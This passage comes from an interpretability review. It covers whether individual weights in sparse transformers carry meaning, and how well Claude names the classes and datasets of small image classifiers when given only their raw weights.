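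In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context that attention brings in from other words. Patches in a vision transformer also exchange information through attention, so weights might describe colour and texture features better than features that depend on how an object's parts are arranged, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a single weight can have a meaning. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. For a good rule, the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the lost performance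 and the second at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and remain accurate on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

One weight in the code model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine non-zero incoming weights, several of which matter for numbers of different digit lengths. The label "number detector" was correct but left out this difference between the weights.

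The rates are a lower bound, because the rules can only refer to nearby words and can't express an idea such as "a person's name". The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, the gap between sparse and dense models is large and appears with every language model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used to write the rules. InceptionV1 is dense, so most of its individual weights probably have no simple meaning. The successful readings relied on patterns across many weights, such as a band that turns with a curve.

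### Giving the weights to a language model

A more ambitious way to avoid hand work is to let a language model read the weights. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could use a small network's weights alone to name the game the network had learned to play. Their prompt did say what each input channel represented, which supplied some of the meanings needed to interpret the weights.

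Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed most of that help. He trained convolutional image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, rounded to three decimals. The prompt included the layer formulas but no class names, and the model had no tools and could not run the network. The most basic task was to identify the training images:

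| Training images | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles | CIFAR-10 | 90–92% |
| KMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters | MNIST | 80–85% |
| Cats and dogs | CIFAKE once, cats and dogs once | 30–35% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10, three times | 45–60% |
| SAT-6, satellite images of land | Animal photographs | 70% |

For the satellite images, the task was to describe the images and say what each output meant, and none of the six outputs was named correctly. The network was 99.57% accurate, so poor training didn't cause the failure.

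Claude's local calculations were much better than its names. For networks that Ahmed had stopped after three training steps, it inferred the approximate length of training from a few stored statistics. These statistics typically start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each step, so values near 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 implied about three steps. In the CIFAR-10 network, it found the pattern of signs in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

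In the most revealing experiment, Ahmed changed only the order of the outputs, moving CIFAR-10's vehicles from outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group in its new place but named the classes by the standard order, so it labelled automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. In a session with the original order, Claude had named all ten classes correctly but acknowledged this limitation: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

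Claude made a similar mistake with the satellite network. It correctly linked a green feature to output 4, which stands for trees, but called the output "frog". A human reader with a list of weights and a strong expectation could make the same error. Researchers working on InceptionV1 had pictures and photographs for each neuron, and the true class names for the network's outputs.

Claude reported that it had looked at only a small part of the weights in the middle layers. This partial view led to errors like those an incomplete diagram can cause. In a network trained on cats and dogs, Claude sampled 10 of the 78 hidden units, concluded that the evidence for a class was strongest in the top row of the image, and took this as a sign of heads and ears. Across all 78 units, the evidence is strongest in the second row.

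Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and Ahmed had no second person to check the scores. He notes that tracing 125,000 weights in one reply without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. As a next step, he proposes giving the model Python, which would make the test of weight reading fairer. He also cites a system of language models trained specifically to read weights, with code to do some of the computation. It simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. But Claude could not have learned from accurate simulation alone that output 4 stood for trees.
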